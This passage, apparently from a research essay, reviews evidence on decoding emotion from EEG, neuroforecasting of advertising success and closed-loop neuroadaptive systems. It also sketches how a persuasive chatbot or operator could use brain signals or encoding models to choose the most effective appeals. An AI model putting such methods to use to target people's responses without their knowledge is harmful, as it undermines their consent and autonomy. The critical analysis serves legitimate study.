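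The researchers then put an EEG cap on a watermelon, which has no emotions to decode. They recorded it for over an hour, divided the recording into 40 one-minute clips and gave each clip a random label. Shuffling segments inflated accuracy in the same way as before. Using the test data to help choose the decoder's settings raised its accuracy on the watermelon from 50.5% to 77.6%.

Khan and colleagues also reviewed 101 papers on DEAP, favouring the most cited. They judged that 58 had probably leaked data through segmentation, and that 88 made at least one of four serious errors. They had to rely mostly on the papers' own descriptions, so some of these judgements may be wrong. Even so, the high accuracies reported in this literature are weak evidence that anyone can decode emotions from EEG.

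Another error is to save many versions of a decoder during training and report whichever scores best on the test. *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (Suo, Wang and Li, 2026) tested this on SEED. Choosing from 80 versions instead of 5 raised one decoder's score by 6.2 points on the clips used to make the choice, but brought no improvement on other clips from the same session. When the decoder was trained on one session and tested on another, 2.8 to 4.5 points of the gain carried over to other clips. Choosing from more versions can therefore find a decoder that is better, as well as one that scored well by chance. But the choice relied on emotion labels from the person and session being tested, which a product would not normally have.

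### Learning the clip instead of the feeling

Even when tested on new people, a decoder can give the right label without detecting any emotion. In SEED and FACED, everyone watches the same clips and every clip has a fixed label, so a decoder can learn the brain signals each clip produces and recognise them in a new person. Brains respond to cuts, brightness and speech, which gives the decoder many cues for identifying the clip.

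Xu and Plataniotis looked for this shortcut in three published decoders. The decoders' internal representations identified the exact clip six to fifteen times as often as chance. They then tested each decoder on people absent from the final stage of training. After a correction for bias in the test, accuracy was between 2 and 44 points lower on clips that were also absent from that stage than on familiar clips.

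The table shows results for the simplest FACED task, distinguishing positive clips from negative ones. The last column gives the results after Xu and Plataniotis shuffled the training labels, which left no real pattern to learn.

| Decoder | New people, familiar clips | New people, new clips | New people, new clips, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
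| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

Chance is 50%, but the decoders scored around 60% even with shuffled labels, because their published code picks the version that does best on the test data. On new clips, DAEST, which had looked like the best of the three decoders, and CLISA did about as well with shuffled labels as with real ones. MSHCL kept most of its accuracy on new clips and scored 16 points higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, which suggests that it had learned something more general about pleasant and unpleasant clips. Its result may still be inflated, because an earlier stage of training had used all the clips, including the new ones.

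The cross-person figures from LibEER and EEG-FM-Compass have the same weakness, because their test subjects also watched clips that were already familiar to the decoder. LibEER's within-person result on SEED avoids this problem because the test clips were new to the decoder. It is probably the best evidence in these benchmarks that EEG contains usable information about emotion, at least for a decoder fitted to one person in one sitting. A persuasive chatbot would need more than this, because it constantly writes new sentences and could not use a decoder that only recognises old material.

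### Muscles, ratings and hidden feelings

Facial muscles also produce electrical signals, which are often stronger at the scalp than the brain's. When people smile, frown or clench their jaws, much of the signal falls in the higher frequency bands that emotion decoders use. A decoder trained on responses to comedies and tragedies may therefore be partly detecting smiles. LibEER's cleaning procedure targets eye movements, but some muscle activity probably remains.

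This might not matter to a company that only wants to know whether its customer is amused, but it matters a great deal for judging what a brain interface adds, because a camera can also detect a smile. To show that EEG adds something, researchers would have to compare it with video of the face, or show that it still works when the face is expressionless.

The labels are a harder problem because each one covers a minute or more of video. In DEAP, viewers give one set of ratings after each one-minute video. Researchers usually split the scale in the middle, so a valence rating of 5 counts as low and a 6 counts as high. SEED gives a single label to about four minutes of film, although few people feel the same way for that long. A decoder may produce an estimate every second, but there is no second-by-second record of feelings to check it against.

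Self-report also limits what these studies can show about hidden emotions. If a decoder classifies someone as upset but they report feeling fine, the standard test counts this as a decoder error. The test cannot distinguish a real error from a case where the decoder is right and the person is hiding something. The claim that brain signals reveal what people won't admit therefore needs other evidence, such as whether the signals predict people's later behavior.

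### Do emotions have stable neural signatures?

Psychologists disagree about whether each emotion has a consistent pattern for a decoder to find. Those in the tradition associated with Paul Ekman think that a few basic emotions, such as fear, anger and disgust, evolved to deal with recurring problems, and that each has a characteristic response in the body and brain. If they are right, better sensors and more data should eventually produce a decoder that works on almost anyone.

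Lisa Feldman Barrett, a prominent critic of this view, argues that "fear" names a varied collection of episodes. Someone afraid of a snake and someone afraid of an exam may have little in common physically. In her view, the brain constructs each episode from general-purpose processes, and no single pattern of activity is present in every case.

Defenders of neural signatures point to fMRI studies in which decoders distinguished several emotions better than chance, including in people whose scans were not in the training data. Barrett's side replies that a decoder can succeed without finding a signature. A program can tell legal contracts from children's stories by counting words, even though no particular word has to appear in every contract. Similarly, a statistical pattern can separate fear from anger on average, even if it isn't what makes any particular episode an episode of fear.

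The EEG studies don't establish whether Barrett's theory is right. The theory would predict that decoders fail on new clips, but EEG's low spatial resolution and small datasets could cause the same failures. Fine distinctions between emotions are currently hard to decode. On MPED, a dataset with seven emotion categories, the best within-person result in LibEER was 26%, against about 14% for guessing.

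For persuasion, the dispute mainly affects how much time and data decoding would take. If signatures are stable, a company could train one decoder and use it on everybody. Otherwise, it would probably have to learn how each user responds in each kind of situation, which would still be feasible for a chatbot that someone talks to every day.

### Attention and workload

Attention and mental workload seem easier to decode than emotion. Researchers can control them more directly, for example by giving people harder sums, so the labels depend less on self-reports.

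*EEG-FM-Compass* provides a direct comparison, because it ran the same kinds of decoder on SEED and on EEGMat, which contrasts mental arithmetic with rest. The raw accuracies aren't comparable, since SEED has three labels and EEGMat two. One way to adjust for this is to ask how far a decoder gets from chance to perfection:

k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On new people, the best decoder was 53.6% accurate for emotion on SEED (k about 0.30) and 74.1% accurate for workload on EEGMat (k about 0.48). Within a person, the gap between emotion and workload was much larger, with a k of 0.34 for emotion and 0.91 for workload, where a traditional method was 95.6% accurate.

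That last figure needs caution because each person in EEGMat has only one recording at rest, followed by one during arithmetic. A decoder fitted to one person could therefore be relying partly on the same slow drifts over time that affected the watermelon recordings. Arithmetic also differs from rest much more than an interesting sentence differs from a dull one.

Other workload results are less encouraging. Seven of Lu and colleagues' ten pretrained networks performed near chance on a dataset with three levels of workload, even though the training data included other recordings from the same people. They trained only a simple final layer on top of each network, so further training might have helped.

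EEG-FM-Compass measured decoders' error in estimating alertness on a continuous scale. The best decoder's typical error was 0.228 on new people and more than a third lower, at 0.142, when it had some data from the person.

Attention to speech is closer to what a persuader would want to measure. In these experiments, a person hears two speakers at once and a decoder tries to identify which one they are following. It can compare the EEG with the sound of each voice, because brain activity tracks the voice a listener is following more closely than the one they are ignoring. An emotion decoder has no such external signal to compare with the EEG.

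Leakage is a problem in this field as well. *CoupleFlow* (2026) compares several ways of splitting the data and finds that accuracy is inflated when the decoder is tested on short windows from the same trials as its training data. Testing listeners on stories they had already heard in another trial did not inflate accuracy, as long as the decoder had not been trained on any part of the test trial. Speech attention was among the hardest tasks for the pretrained networks in OmniEEG-Bench, which had only two seconds of EEG for each decision.

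Decoders probably identify workload more accurately than valence when the conditions being compared differ greatly, but the evidence doesn't show that they could follow the small changes in attention during an ordinary conversation.

### From the laboratory to a headband

Nearly all of these results come from people who sat still in a laboratory with 32 or 62 electrodes on their heads. A Muse headband records EEG from four places, two on the forehead and two behind the ears. Earpieces cover an even smaller area.

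Lu and colleagues simulated electrode loss by blanking out electrodes at random. Performance generally declined as they removed more, and with 60% or 80% missing, most networks fell close to chance. Going from 62 electrodes to a headband's four removes about 94%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to headbands, because a developer can train a decoder specifically for four fixed positions. But those positions are prone to interference. The forehead is close to the eyes and the muscles used for frowning, and the ears are close to the jaw, which moves whenever the wearer talks. Walking adds more interference as the electrodes shift against the skin.

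A product also has to keep working from one day to the next. *Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that a decoder trained on one session of SEED reached about 88% accuracy on another. But SEED shows the same clips in every session, so the decoder may again have recognised them. On SEED-IV, it reached 74% to 80%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Those recordings still came from a full laboratory cap, which a technician fits more carefully than most people would fit their own earbuds.

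Very few studies test decoders live. Khan and colleagues cite a review of research from 2019 to 2023 in which under 5% of studies focused on classifying emotions in real time. The rest could clean and analyse a complete recording afterwards, which is much easier.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (November 2026) described hardware from the Beijing Institute of Technology that classifies an emotion in 18 microseconds. In the team's network, published in *National Science Review*, each artificial neuron fires at most once per decision, so idle parts of the chip can pause. Each decision uses 2.66 microjoules, about a fortieth of what EEGNet used on the same type of hardware. At one decision a second, that is about 0.23 joules a day, a tiny fraction of the energy in an earbud's battery.

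The same article reports an accuracy of up to 96.85% on SEED, but the chip's speed and efficiency are not evidence for that figure. The researchers tested their system on five existing datasets, including SEED and DEAP, so how to interpret the figure depends on whether the people and clips in the test were new to the system. The calculation takes 18 microseconds, but the system must record EEG before it can respond. If a decoder needs one second of EEG to make an estimate, the recording takes about 55,000 times as long as the calculation. The main advance is that a small device could decode all day without sending the data to a server, which might protect the wearer's privacy or make the decoding harder to notice.

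### How often an alarm is right

Accuracy on a balanced test can also be a poor guide to how a decoder would perform in practice. SEED has equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative clips, but the moments that interest a persuader may be rare.

If a listener is receptive to an offer in 10 of every 100 moments, a decoder with 80% sensitivity (the share of receptive moments it detects) and 80% specificity (the share of other moments it correctly ignores) will flag 8 of the 10 receptive moments and 18 of the 90 others. Only 8 of its 26 flags, or 31%, will be correct.

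| Sensitivity and specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 5.8 | 37.8 | 13% |
| 80% | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |

The first row roughly matches LibEER's best cross-person accuracy for valence on DEAP. A persuader who already knows that the listener is receptive 10% of the time would learn almost nothing from such a decoder's alarm.

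The 80% decoder would be a poor basis for telling someone that they are sad, since its alarms would usually be wrong. But a seller who waited for its alarms would make 26 offers instead of 100 and still catch 8 of the 10 good moments. Whether the 18 mistakes matter depends on their effect on the listener, who will soon forget a badly timed joke but may be driven away by repeated requests for money.

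If the decoder took five readings of the same moment and went with the majority, its sensitivity and specificity would both rise to about 94%, and 64% of its alarms would be right. But this assumes that errors in the readings are independent. Neighbouring seconds of EEG are affected by the same drifts and loose electrode, so five readings in a row will often be wrong together.

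## Prediction studies: whether brain responses forecast what persuades

A brain response that reliably correlates with buying, donating or quitting smoking could be useful to a persuader even if no decoder can label it as a particular emotion. Neuromarketing companies look for such responses, and researchers use the term neuroforecasting for predicting the behavior of a large group from the brain activity of a much smaller one.

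Researchers typically put a few dozen volunteers in an fMRI scanner and show them all the same messages. They measure activity in regions they chose in advance, usually because earlier work had linked those regions to reward or to thinking about oneself. Then they compare that activity with what the volunteers did afterwards, or with how many clicks, calls or sales each message got from the public. When they compare it with the public's response, the number of messages matters as much as the number of volunteers, because a study that shows three advertisements to thirty people has only three public results to compare.

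The volunteers usually rate the messages as well, so researchers can check whether the scan was worth the trouble. They fit one statistical model to the ratings and another to the ratings and brain data together. They then compare R², the share of the variation in the outcome that each model accounts for:

added value = R²(ratings and brain) − R²(ratings)

A result of 0.1 means that the brain data account for a further tenth of the variation. But this comparison is with a questionnaire, and an online platform can also use clicks, words and sometimes faces.

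### Sunscreen and cigarettes

In *Predicting persuasion-induced behavior change from the brain*, Falk, Berkman and colleagues (2010) scanned people's brains as they received messages promoting sunscreen, then measured how their sunscreen use changed over the next week. According to Medical Xpress (2010), the participants were 20 people who did not use sunscreen every day. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead, correlated at 0.49 with the change in behaviour. The team also repeatedly fitted a model to some of the participants and tested it on the others. On average, the brain data explained 23% of the variation in behaviour change beyond what people's stated attitudes and intentions explained.

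That gain is large but very uncertain. With 20 people, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.77, so the true relationship could be strong or very weak.

The same researchers then tried to predict public behaviour. *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior* (Berkman, Lieberman and Falk, 2012) tested smokers' responses to three television campaigns for a telephone line that helps people quit. The following details come from an Association for Psychological Science press release, *Small “Neural Focus Groups” Predict Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign Success*. The 31 heavy smokers rated campaign B highest, then A, then C, which they found annoying. Their medial prefrontal activity was highest for C, then B, then A. Calls to the line rose after every campaign, to between 2.8 and 32 times the previous month's level, with the largest increase after C, then B, then A.

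Three campaigns can be ranked in only six ways, so a brain region unrelated to persuasion had a one-in-six chance of matching the ranking by calls. The result is therefore suggestive at best. It also suggests a problem with using pleasure to guide persuasion, because a decoder that correctly detected the smokers' annoyance would have led a broadcaster to drop the most effective campaign.

A larger test, *Functional brain imaging predicts public health campaign success*, used the response to 400,000 emails. Brain activity and self-reports together accounted for up to 65% of the variation in that response. Activity related to thinking about oneself predicted the response when the message made a strong negative case against smoking, but not when it used similar neutral images. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* found that web banners got fewer clicks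 if they produced brain patterns resembling negative emotion. A persuader might therefore have to relearn what a signal means for each new campaign.

### What a scan adds to a questionnaire

*Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (Venkatraman et al., 2015) compared questionnaires, eye tracking, heart rate, skin conductance, EEG and fMRI on the same 37 television advertisements. The outcome to be predicted was advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in spending on the advertisement.

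Questionnaires alone accounted for 65% of the variation in elasticity, and adding fMRI from 33 people raised this to 87%. The best single predictor was activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards. None of the other methods, including EEG, which consumer headsets use, improved significantly on the questionnaires. Bollinger, one of the researchers, warned in *Brain Scans Help Predict Ad Success*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, that the study may have had too little data to detect what the other methods could contribute.

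Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, also found in two experiments that activity in volunteers' nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, predicted the preferences of online groups, while the volunteers' own choices did not significantly predict them. In the first experiment, volunteers in a scanner decided whether to fund 36 film projects from Kickstarter, knowing that one decision, picked at random, would count for real money. In the second, volunteers watched 32 YouTube clips and could skip the rest of each after a few seconds. Online groups of 2,956 and 992 people then gave their own preferences among the same projects and clips.

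| Outcome | People scanned | R² without brain data | R² with brain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales response to advertisements (Venkatraman and colleagues) | 33 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Online choices of film projects (Genevsky and colleagues) | 32 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Online choices of video clips (Genevsky and colleagues) | 33 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The gains in the last column are all about 0.2. However, R² here measures only how well a model fits messages already in the analysis, and adding predictors can never make that fit worse. The gains in the lower two rows also depend on comparing brain data with a weak predictor. When Genevsky and colleagues looked only at the quarter of the online crowdfunding group most like the volunteers in age, education and so on, the volunteers' choices did predict the group's, with an R² of 0.19, and adding brain data raised it to 0.36. Scanning seems to help most when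 researchers can't question the right people, which is rarely a problem for a company with millions of users.

Small studies also tend to overstate effects, because those with striking results are more likely to be published. Cooper, Coronel and colleagues (2025), in *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, pooled the raw data from 16 fMRI datasets, with 572 people and 739 messages on subjects from health to crowdfunding. Activity in brain regions involved in reward, and in those involved in thinking about what other people think, correlated with how effective the messages were, both for the people scanned and for large audiences. For large audiences, brain activity also added information beyond what the scanned people had reported about the messages.

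The effect was small, however. The researchers told the science journalist Dolan that its Cohen's d was about 0.22 at the population level (*Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*, 2026). Cohen's d is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and 0.22 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.11, or about 1% of the variation. If an advertiser split its messages into halves by how much of the relevant brain activity they produced, and the higher half did better by 0.22 standard deviations, a message picked at random from that half would beat one from the lower half about 56% of the time. That might still be worth paying for if the advertiser is spending a large budget on the messages it chooses.

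### Groceries

*Does fMRI Data Improve Predictions of Product Adoption by Store Managers*, a 2026 study in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, separates a store manager's decision to stock a new product from shoppers' later decisions to buy it, which earlier work had treated as one. Paulo Albuquerque, of the business school INSEAD, and his colleagues tried to forecast both for 56 foods and drinks at a German chain with nearly 7,000 stores. They surveyed 1,451 customers and scanned the brains of another 44 people, who looked at each product with its price and could buy it with real money.

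In *Can brain scans help retailers predict grocery sales?*, Dolan (2026) reported in November that the survey was best at predicting what managers would stock. It cut the forecasting error by 11.3% compared with a model based on prices and promotions. The scans were best at predicting sales per store, where they improved accuracy by 18%. The researchers add in INSEAD Knowledge's *When Brain Scans Beat Surveys (and When They Don't)* that the most useful survey question for predicting stocking was whether *other* people would buy the product. The scans' advantage was clearest for products that customers considered innovative. People could report accurately on familiar things but were poor at predicting how they would behave towards new ones.

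How much the scans improve a forecast also depends on the model they are compared with. In *Predicting Sales of New Consumer Packaged Products with fMRI* (2021), an earlier version of the work, Varga, Tusche and colleagues fitted their models to 34 products and tested them on 17 others, a harder test than fitting alone. Scans improved the forecast by 28.6%, but only over a naive model that used the average sales of older products. The 18% in the published study is an improvement over a model that already included prices and promotions.

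Even a modest improvement can save a retailer money. INSEAD Knowledge estimates that a scanning study of 50 products costs around €30,000, and that fMRI data could save the chain about €56,000 a year in unsold or missing stock. But participants in the scanner saw only a picture of a product and a price, with no argument or campaign. The study is good evidence that brain activity can reveal existing demand, but it provides little evidence about how to create demand.

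Nearly all the stronger results come from fMRI, which requires a scanner that customers can't wear. But Varga and colleagues cite studies in which EEG predicted cinema takings and television audiences better than viewers' stated preferences did, including one that recorded 58 people with mobile EEG as they watched 13 film trailers. They also point out that different studies relied on different EEG signals, so there is less agreement about what to measure than with fMRI. A company that wanted to use a headset for this would have no standard signal to start from.

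### Listeners who resist

Some researchers look at the timing of brain activity as well as its strength. Intersubject correlation measures how closely one person's brain activity rises and falls with that of others who hear or watch the same thing. A designer of a persuasive system might take high synchrony as a sign that the audience is gripped, and some evidence supports this. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* links synchrony to the persuasiveness of propaganda videos from the Islamic State group. In *Neural mechanisms of expert persuasion on willingness to pay for sugar*, an EEG study, synchrony across the group was associated with the success of a talk on healthy eating.

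*Deciphering the neural responses to a naturalistic persuasive message* (Ntoumanis, Sheronova and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the reverse with fMRI. Fifty people bid on sugary products, sugar-free products and non-food items, listened to a healthy-eating appeal, then bid again. The appeal changed the bids, but brain activity during listening was more synchronized among the people who resisted it. The extra synchrony appeared partly in the default mode network, a set of regions often active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander.

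The people the appeal persuaded may each have been relating it to their own diet, which would make their brain activity diverge, though the scans alone can't confirm that. The researchers conclude that people process persuasion individually, and they see the result as support for tailoring health messages. Using sensors to do this could go wrong, however, because a chatbot that treated synchrony as agreement would have kept making the same appeal to the listeners it was failing to convince.

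If people process messages so differently, a scan might at least help match messages to people. In *Brain and Behavior in Persuasion* (2025), Di Plinio, Aquino and colleagues tested one form of matching. They used questionnaires to measure how strongly 35 people were drawn to emotion and to effortful thinking. In the scanner, the participants read 20 short advertisements. Half appealed to feeling, for example by describing a pullover's soft wool and fresh scent, and half gave facts, such as that the pullover was pure merino.

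Earlier research found that people change their attitudes more when a message matches their orientation. In this study, orientation did not predict which kind of message led people to rate a product more highly (p = 0.79). But in brain regions with connections to many networks, emotion-oriented people tended to show more activity when the type of message agreed with their evaluation, while thinking-oriented people tended to show more when it didn't. This result describes how brain activity related to ratings, not how much anyone was persuaded. With so few participants, the study can't rule out a useful matching effect, but it gives a persuader no reason to expect that scanning people first would help.

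### The hit-song claim

The highest accuracy claimed in this field is 97%, for telling hit songs from flops. Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak reported it in *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (2023). They played 24 songs to 33 people, and a streaming service had told them which songs were hits. They recorded listeners' responses with a heart sensor, and a commercial platform converted the readings into estimates of brain states. Zak had founded the company behind the platform.

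A simple statistical model was right 69% of the time. The researchers reached 97% by generating a much larger set of synthetic records from their data and applying machine learning to those. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that this was data leakage, the same error that made a decoder appear to detect emotions in a watermelon. Synthetic records copy the patterns in the originals, so a model trained on some of them and tested on others is being tested on patterns that were already in its training data.

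The 97% figure can't be the share of the 24 songs classified correctly, because 23 correct would be 96% and all 24 would be 100%. To show that the method works, the researchers would need to test it on songs not used to build the model, ideally before anyone knew which would succeed.

An older study came closer to that. Varga and colleagues describe how Berns and Moore scanned 27 people as they listened to 120 unknown songs, then looked up the sales of 87 of those songs three years later. Activity in the ventral striatum predicted sales, while the listeners' own ratings did not. This more modest result is much easier to believe because nobody could have known the sales figures at the time of the scans.

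### Testing messages on a simulated brain

Forecasting from brain responses has so far required scanning people, but an encoding model could remove that step because it predicts the brain's response from the content alone. Meta's TRIBE, released in 2025, predicts the fMRI signal across the brain, moment by moment, from a film's video, sound and words. Meta's researchers fed the outputs of existing video, audio and text models into another network, which they trained on scans of four people who had each watched many hours of television and films. TRIBE won the 2025 Algonauts contest, in which teams predict brain responses to films their models haven't seen. Its successor, TRIBE v2, draws on data from several hundred people and can make predictions for people outside that group.

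A persuader could use such a model in place of a test audience. A language model would write a thousand versions of an appeal, the encoding model would predict how strongly each would activate the ventral striatum, and the persuader would send the version with the highest score. Nobody, including the recipients, would need to wear a sensor. The chatbot trained on brain signals in the earlier example needed a few thousand paid volunteers to supply the rewards, but this method could use scans that scientists had already made for other purposes.

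There are reasons to expect less from this than it first seems to offer. One is that errors build up. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the predicted brain response to a message has a correlation of 0.6 with the real one. The real response has a correlation of about 0.11 with success, going by the pooled analysis. If the prediction is informative about success only through the brain response, its own correlation with success is the product:

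0.6 × 0.11 ≈ 0.07

That accounts for about 0.5% of the variation. Picking the highest-scoring of a thousand versions also favours those the model overrates, so the winner may affect a real brain less than its score suggests.

The other reason is that an encoding model's only input is the message, and a platform can train a different model to predict clicks or purchases from the same message. With enough past results to train on, predicting the brain response first would add nothing. The scans could help when results are scarce, as they are for a new kind of product or a campaign that will run only once. This fits the grocery study, in which scans helped most with innovative products.

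Encoding models complicate the argument about read-only interfaces. If they worked well, brain research would make persuasion more effective even when the person being persuaded wore no brain interface. But they can't detect whether that person is tired or irritated at the time, which is what a headset would be for.

### From the average to one person

Why might brain activity predict the public's choices better than the volunteers' own choices do? Genevsky and colleagues explain it by splitting the value that a person *i* places on an option *o* into two parts:

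U(i, o) = V(o) + v(i, o)

The first part, V, is the same for everyone, and the second, v, varies from person to person. In a large group, the individual parts mostly cancel out, so a signal that tracks V can forecast the group's choices very well, but it doesn't show how any one person differs from the rest.

If V makes up a share *s* of the variation in people's responses, then a perfect measurement of V has the following correlation with the average response of *n* people:

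r = √( s / (s + (1 − s)/n) )

Suppose that only a tenth of the variation is shared, so s is 0.1.

| People in the average | Correlation with a perfect measure of V |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 |

So a forecast for a thousand people can be almost perfect even if we know only 10% of what makes one of them respond. The size of the shared part is invented here, but some evidence supports the pattern. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people as they chose crowdfunding projects. Activity in both the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted each person's own choices, but only the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects the public would fund. In the 2025 experiments, responses in the nucleus accumbens were also more alike across people. Neuroscience News reports that in the pooled analysis,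 emotional brain activity predicted success with large audiences but not with the individuals in the scanner.

The explanation isn't settled. In the 2012 study, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex matched the calls to the quit line, and *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* only partly supports the idea that the ventral striatum is predictive for every kind of product. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that different markets may depend on different parts of the decision.

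Brain responses can predict what individuals will do, as the sunscreen study also suggests, but prediction alone isn't enough to steer their behavior. For example, a signal that identifies likely donors doesn't help the charity's chatbot choose an appeal if the same appeal works best on everyone.

To find out whether a signal helps in choosing between appeals, researchers would have to assign the appeals at random and check whether the signal changes which one works better. Prediction studies don't do this. Researchers have yet to answer even the simpler causal question of whether a message designed to produce more of the right brain activity would persuade more people. The researchers behind the pooled analysis told Dolan they want to test this experimentally next.

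## Closed-loop experiments: systems that change what they show in response to brain signals

In a closed-loop experiment, a machine responds to a person's brain signals while the person is still watching. In Berlin, Zander and colleagues fitted 19 people with 64 electrodes each and had them watch a cursor jump around a grid every three seconds. A red mark in one corner showed the cursor's target. After each jump, participants pressed a key to say whether it was acceptable, but the key presses did not affect the cursor. For 16 participants, the system instead used their EEG to learn how to move the cursor, and they did not know they were influencing it. The other three took part only in calibration.

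### Steering a cursor without knowing it

The system repeats a cycle of three steps. First, the cursor jumps, which also serves as a probe because it provokes a brain response. The software then classifies that response as "correct" or "incorrect", using the voltages from 50 to 450 milliseconds after the jump. Finally, it adjusts the odds of future jumps to favor directions that drew a "correct" response.

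Suppose the target is in the bottom left corner. If the cursor happens to jump down and left, the person's brain response will probably resemble the ones that followed good jumps during calibration, and the software makes that direction more likely. A wrong classification does limited damage because it only changes the odds, and later responses can correct them.

Calibration used 600 random cursor jumps per person. The classifier learned from these to distinguish jumps straight towards the target from jumps at least 135 degrees off course. The table gives the median number of jumps the cursor then took to reach its target.

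| Grid | Random jumps | Guided by EEG | Perfect feedback (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 by 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

On the larger grid, which the classifier had never seen, the cursor took 23 jumps with EEG feedback, compared with 90 at random and 14 with perfect feedback, so EEG closed 88% of the gap between the two. Since the participants didn't know they were steering, the result can't be due to their trying harder or expecting the system to work. EEG steering would still be a poor way to move a cursor, because the 23 jumps took over a minute. Four diagonal jumps were enough to cross the grid, so someone with arrow keys could have finished in a few seconds.

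The signal came mainly from the medial prefrontal cortex, the region whose activity correlated with later sunscreen use in the prediction studies. In this experiment, the signal changed steadily with something much simpler, the angle between the jump and the direction of the target. Zander and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how well the jump matched what the person expected.

Participants in this experiment steered the cursor without knowing it, but the cursor did not change their goals, which the researchers had assigned and which stayed the same throughout. Zander and colleagues also imagine less innocent systems, such as an electronic book that detects which events a reader enjoys and rewrites the following pages to suit, without the reader needing to know. They warn that such a system could serve an agenda that conflicts with its user's intentions, and that relying on automatic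 responses endangers informed consent.

*Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema* (2026) describes software that alters the look of a film in less than a second as the viewer's EEG changes, without changing the plot, dialogue or order of scenes. Fast adaptation is therefore feasible, but this system cannot detect whether a viewer likes the result, because it responds only to a single measure of how complex the EEG signal is.

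### Generating faces from brain responses

The cursor had at most eight possible moves. A generative model gives the software many more options to search because it can produce an almost unlimited number of pictures. *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories* (Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2020) used a network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face. Thirty people at the University of Helsinki viewed two of these faces per second while looking for a category such as blond hair, old age or a smile.

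When someone sees what they are looking for, their EEG shows a larger positive wave, called the P300, beginning about a quarter of a second later. A classifier picked out the faces that seemed to have produced this response. The software then averaged the lists of numbers behind those faces:

ẑ = Σ yᵢ zᵢ / Σ yᵢ

Here zᵢ is the list for face *i*, and yᵢ is 1 if the classifier marked the face as relevant and 0 otherwise. The network turns the average, ẑ, into a new face.

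Averaging makes the method tolerant of errors. Suppose a person is looking for blond hair and a share *p* of the faces the classifier picks are really blond. The result is, on average, *p* times the typical blond list plus (1 − *p*) times the typical dark-haired one. If the classifier gets one pick in five wrong, *p* is 0.8 and the new face is four fifths of the way from a typical dark-haired face to a typical blond one, which is probably close enough for anyone to call it blond.

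The participants came back one to three months later to judge the results. Neither they nor the laboratory assistant knew how the software had made each face.

| How the software made the face | Chosen as matching the category | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From faces classified as relevant | 90% | 4.61 |
| From shuffled classifications | 42.3% | 2.95 |
| From faces classified as irrelevant | 2.5% | 1.09 |

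The shuffled faces matched fairly often because the categories are broad, and many faces are young or female by chance. The 90% is well above that rate, and the worst task, finding people who weren't smiling, reached 77%.

This wasn't yet a closed loop, because no generated face influenced what the person saw next. Generating images was too slow at the time, so Kangassalo and colleagues recorded all the EEG first and made the new faces afterwards, feeding the responses to the model in their original order to imitate a live session.

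People agree less about who is attractive than about who is blond. In 2021, Spapé and several colleagues tried the same general approach on attractiveness. According to the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, 30 volunteers looked at generated portraits and focused on the ones they found attractive, and the software used their EEG to make new portraits for each person. In a double-blind test against matched controls, the new portraits fitted the volunteers' preferences over 80% of the time. Wells gives the figure as 83% in *We are "creating control over a very unknown, complex space"*.

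This is closer to what an advertiser would want, since it produces something new that appeals to a person's taste. But the volunteers had been asked to attend to attractive faces, and the P300 responds to whatever is relevant to a person's task. If the method relied on the P300 again, the signal may have shown that they were following instructions. Someone idly scrolling past the same portraits has no such task and might produce a much weaker response.

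Spapé compares the experiment to the dating app Tinder, except that participants only had to look. Tinder already learns from swipes, so a brain signal would have strong competition. Spapé suggests that the device might one day help identify stereotypes and implicit bias. But the blind test checked the portraits against the volunteers' own judgements, so, like the decoding studies, it could only confirm what people were able to report.

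### Choosing the brain response first

The Helsinki software looked for a picture that matched what a person had in mind. MindPilot, a system that Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, built in Shenzhen, starts from a brain response and searches for a picture that will produce it. Its objective is

u* = argmaxᵤ sim( f(g(u)), y_target )

In this formula, u is a picture, g(u) is the EEG it evokes, and f reduces that EEG to a list of features. y_target is the list of features the operator wants. The function sim measures how similar the two lists are, and equals 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The best picture, u*, is the one that evokes the EEG features most similar to the target.

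Nobody has an equation for g, so the software can't calculate the best picture. Instead, it shows a few pictures, scores the brain responses, and becomes more likely to show the high-scoring pictures and similar ones. It can also have an image generator make a new picture from a blend of two high-scoring ones. The objective doesn't include what the viewer wants. An operator could target the brain response to a picture the viewer is trying to remember or, if anyone could identify it, a response that tends to come before a purchase.

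Li and colleagues tested the idea in three ways, and only one of them used live brain signals to choose the pictures.

| Test | What guided the choice of pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated brain | EEG predicted by a model | Average similarity to the target response rose from 0.60 to 0.85 at the best step |
| Matching a remembered picture | Live EEG from 10 people | Their ratings of similarity to the picture rose over ten steps |
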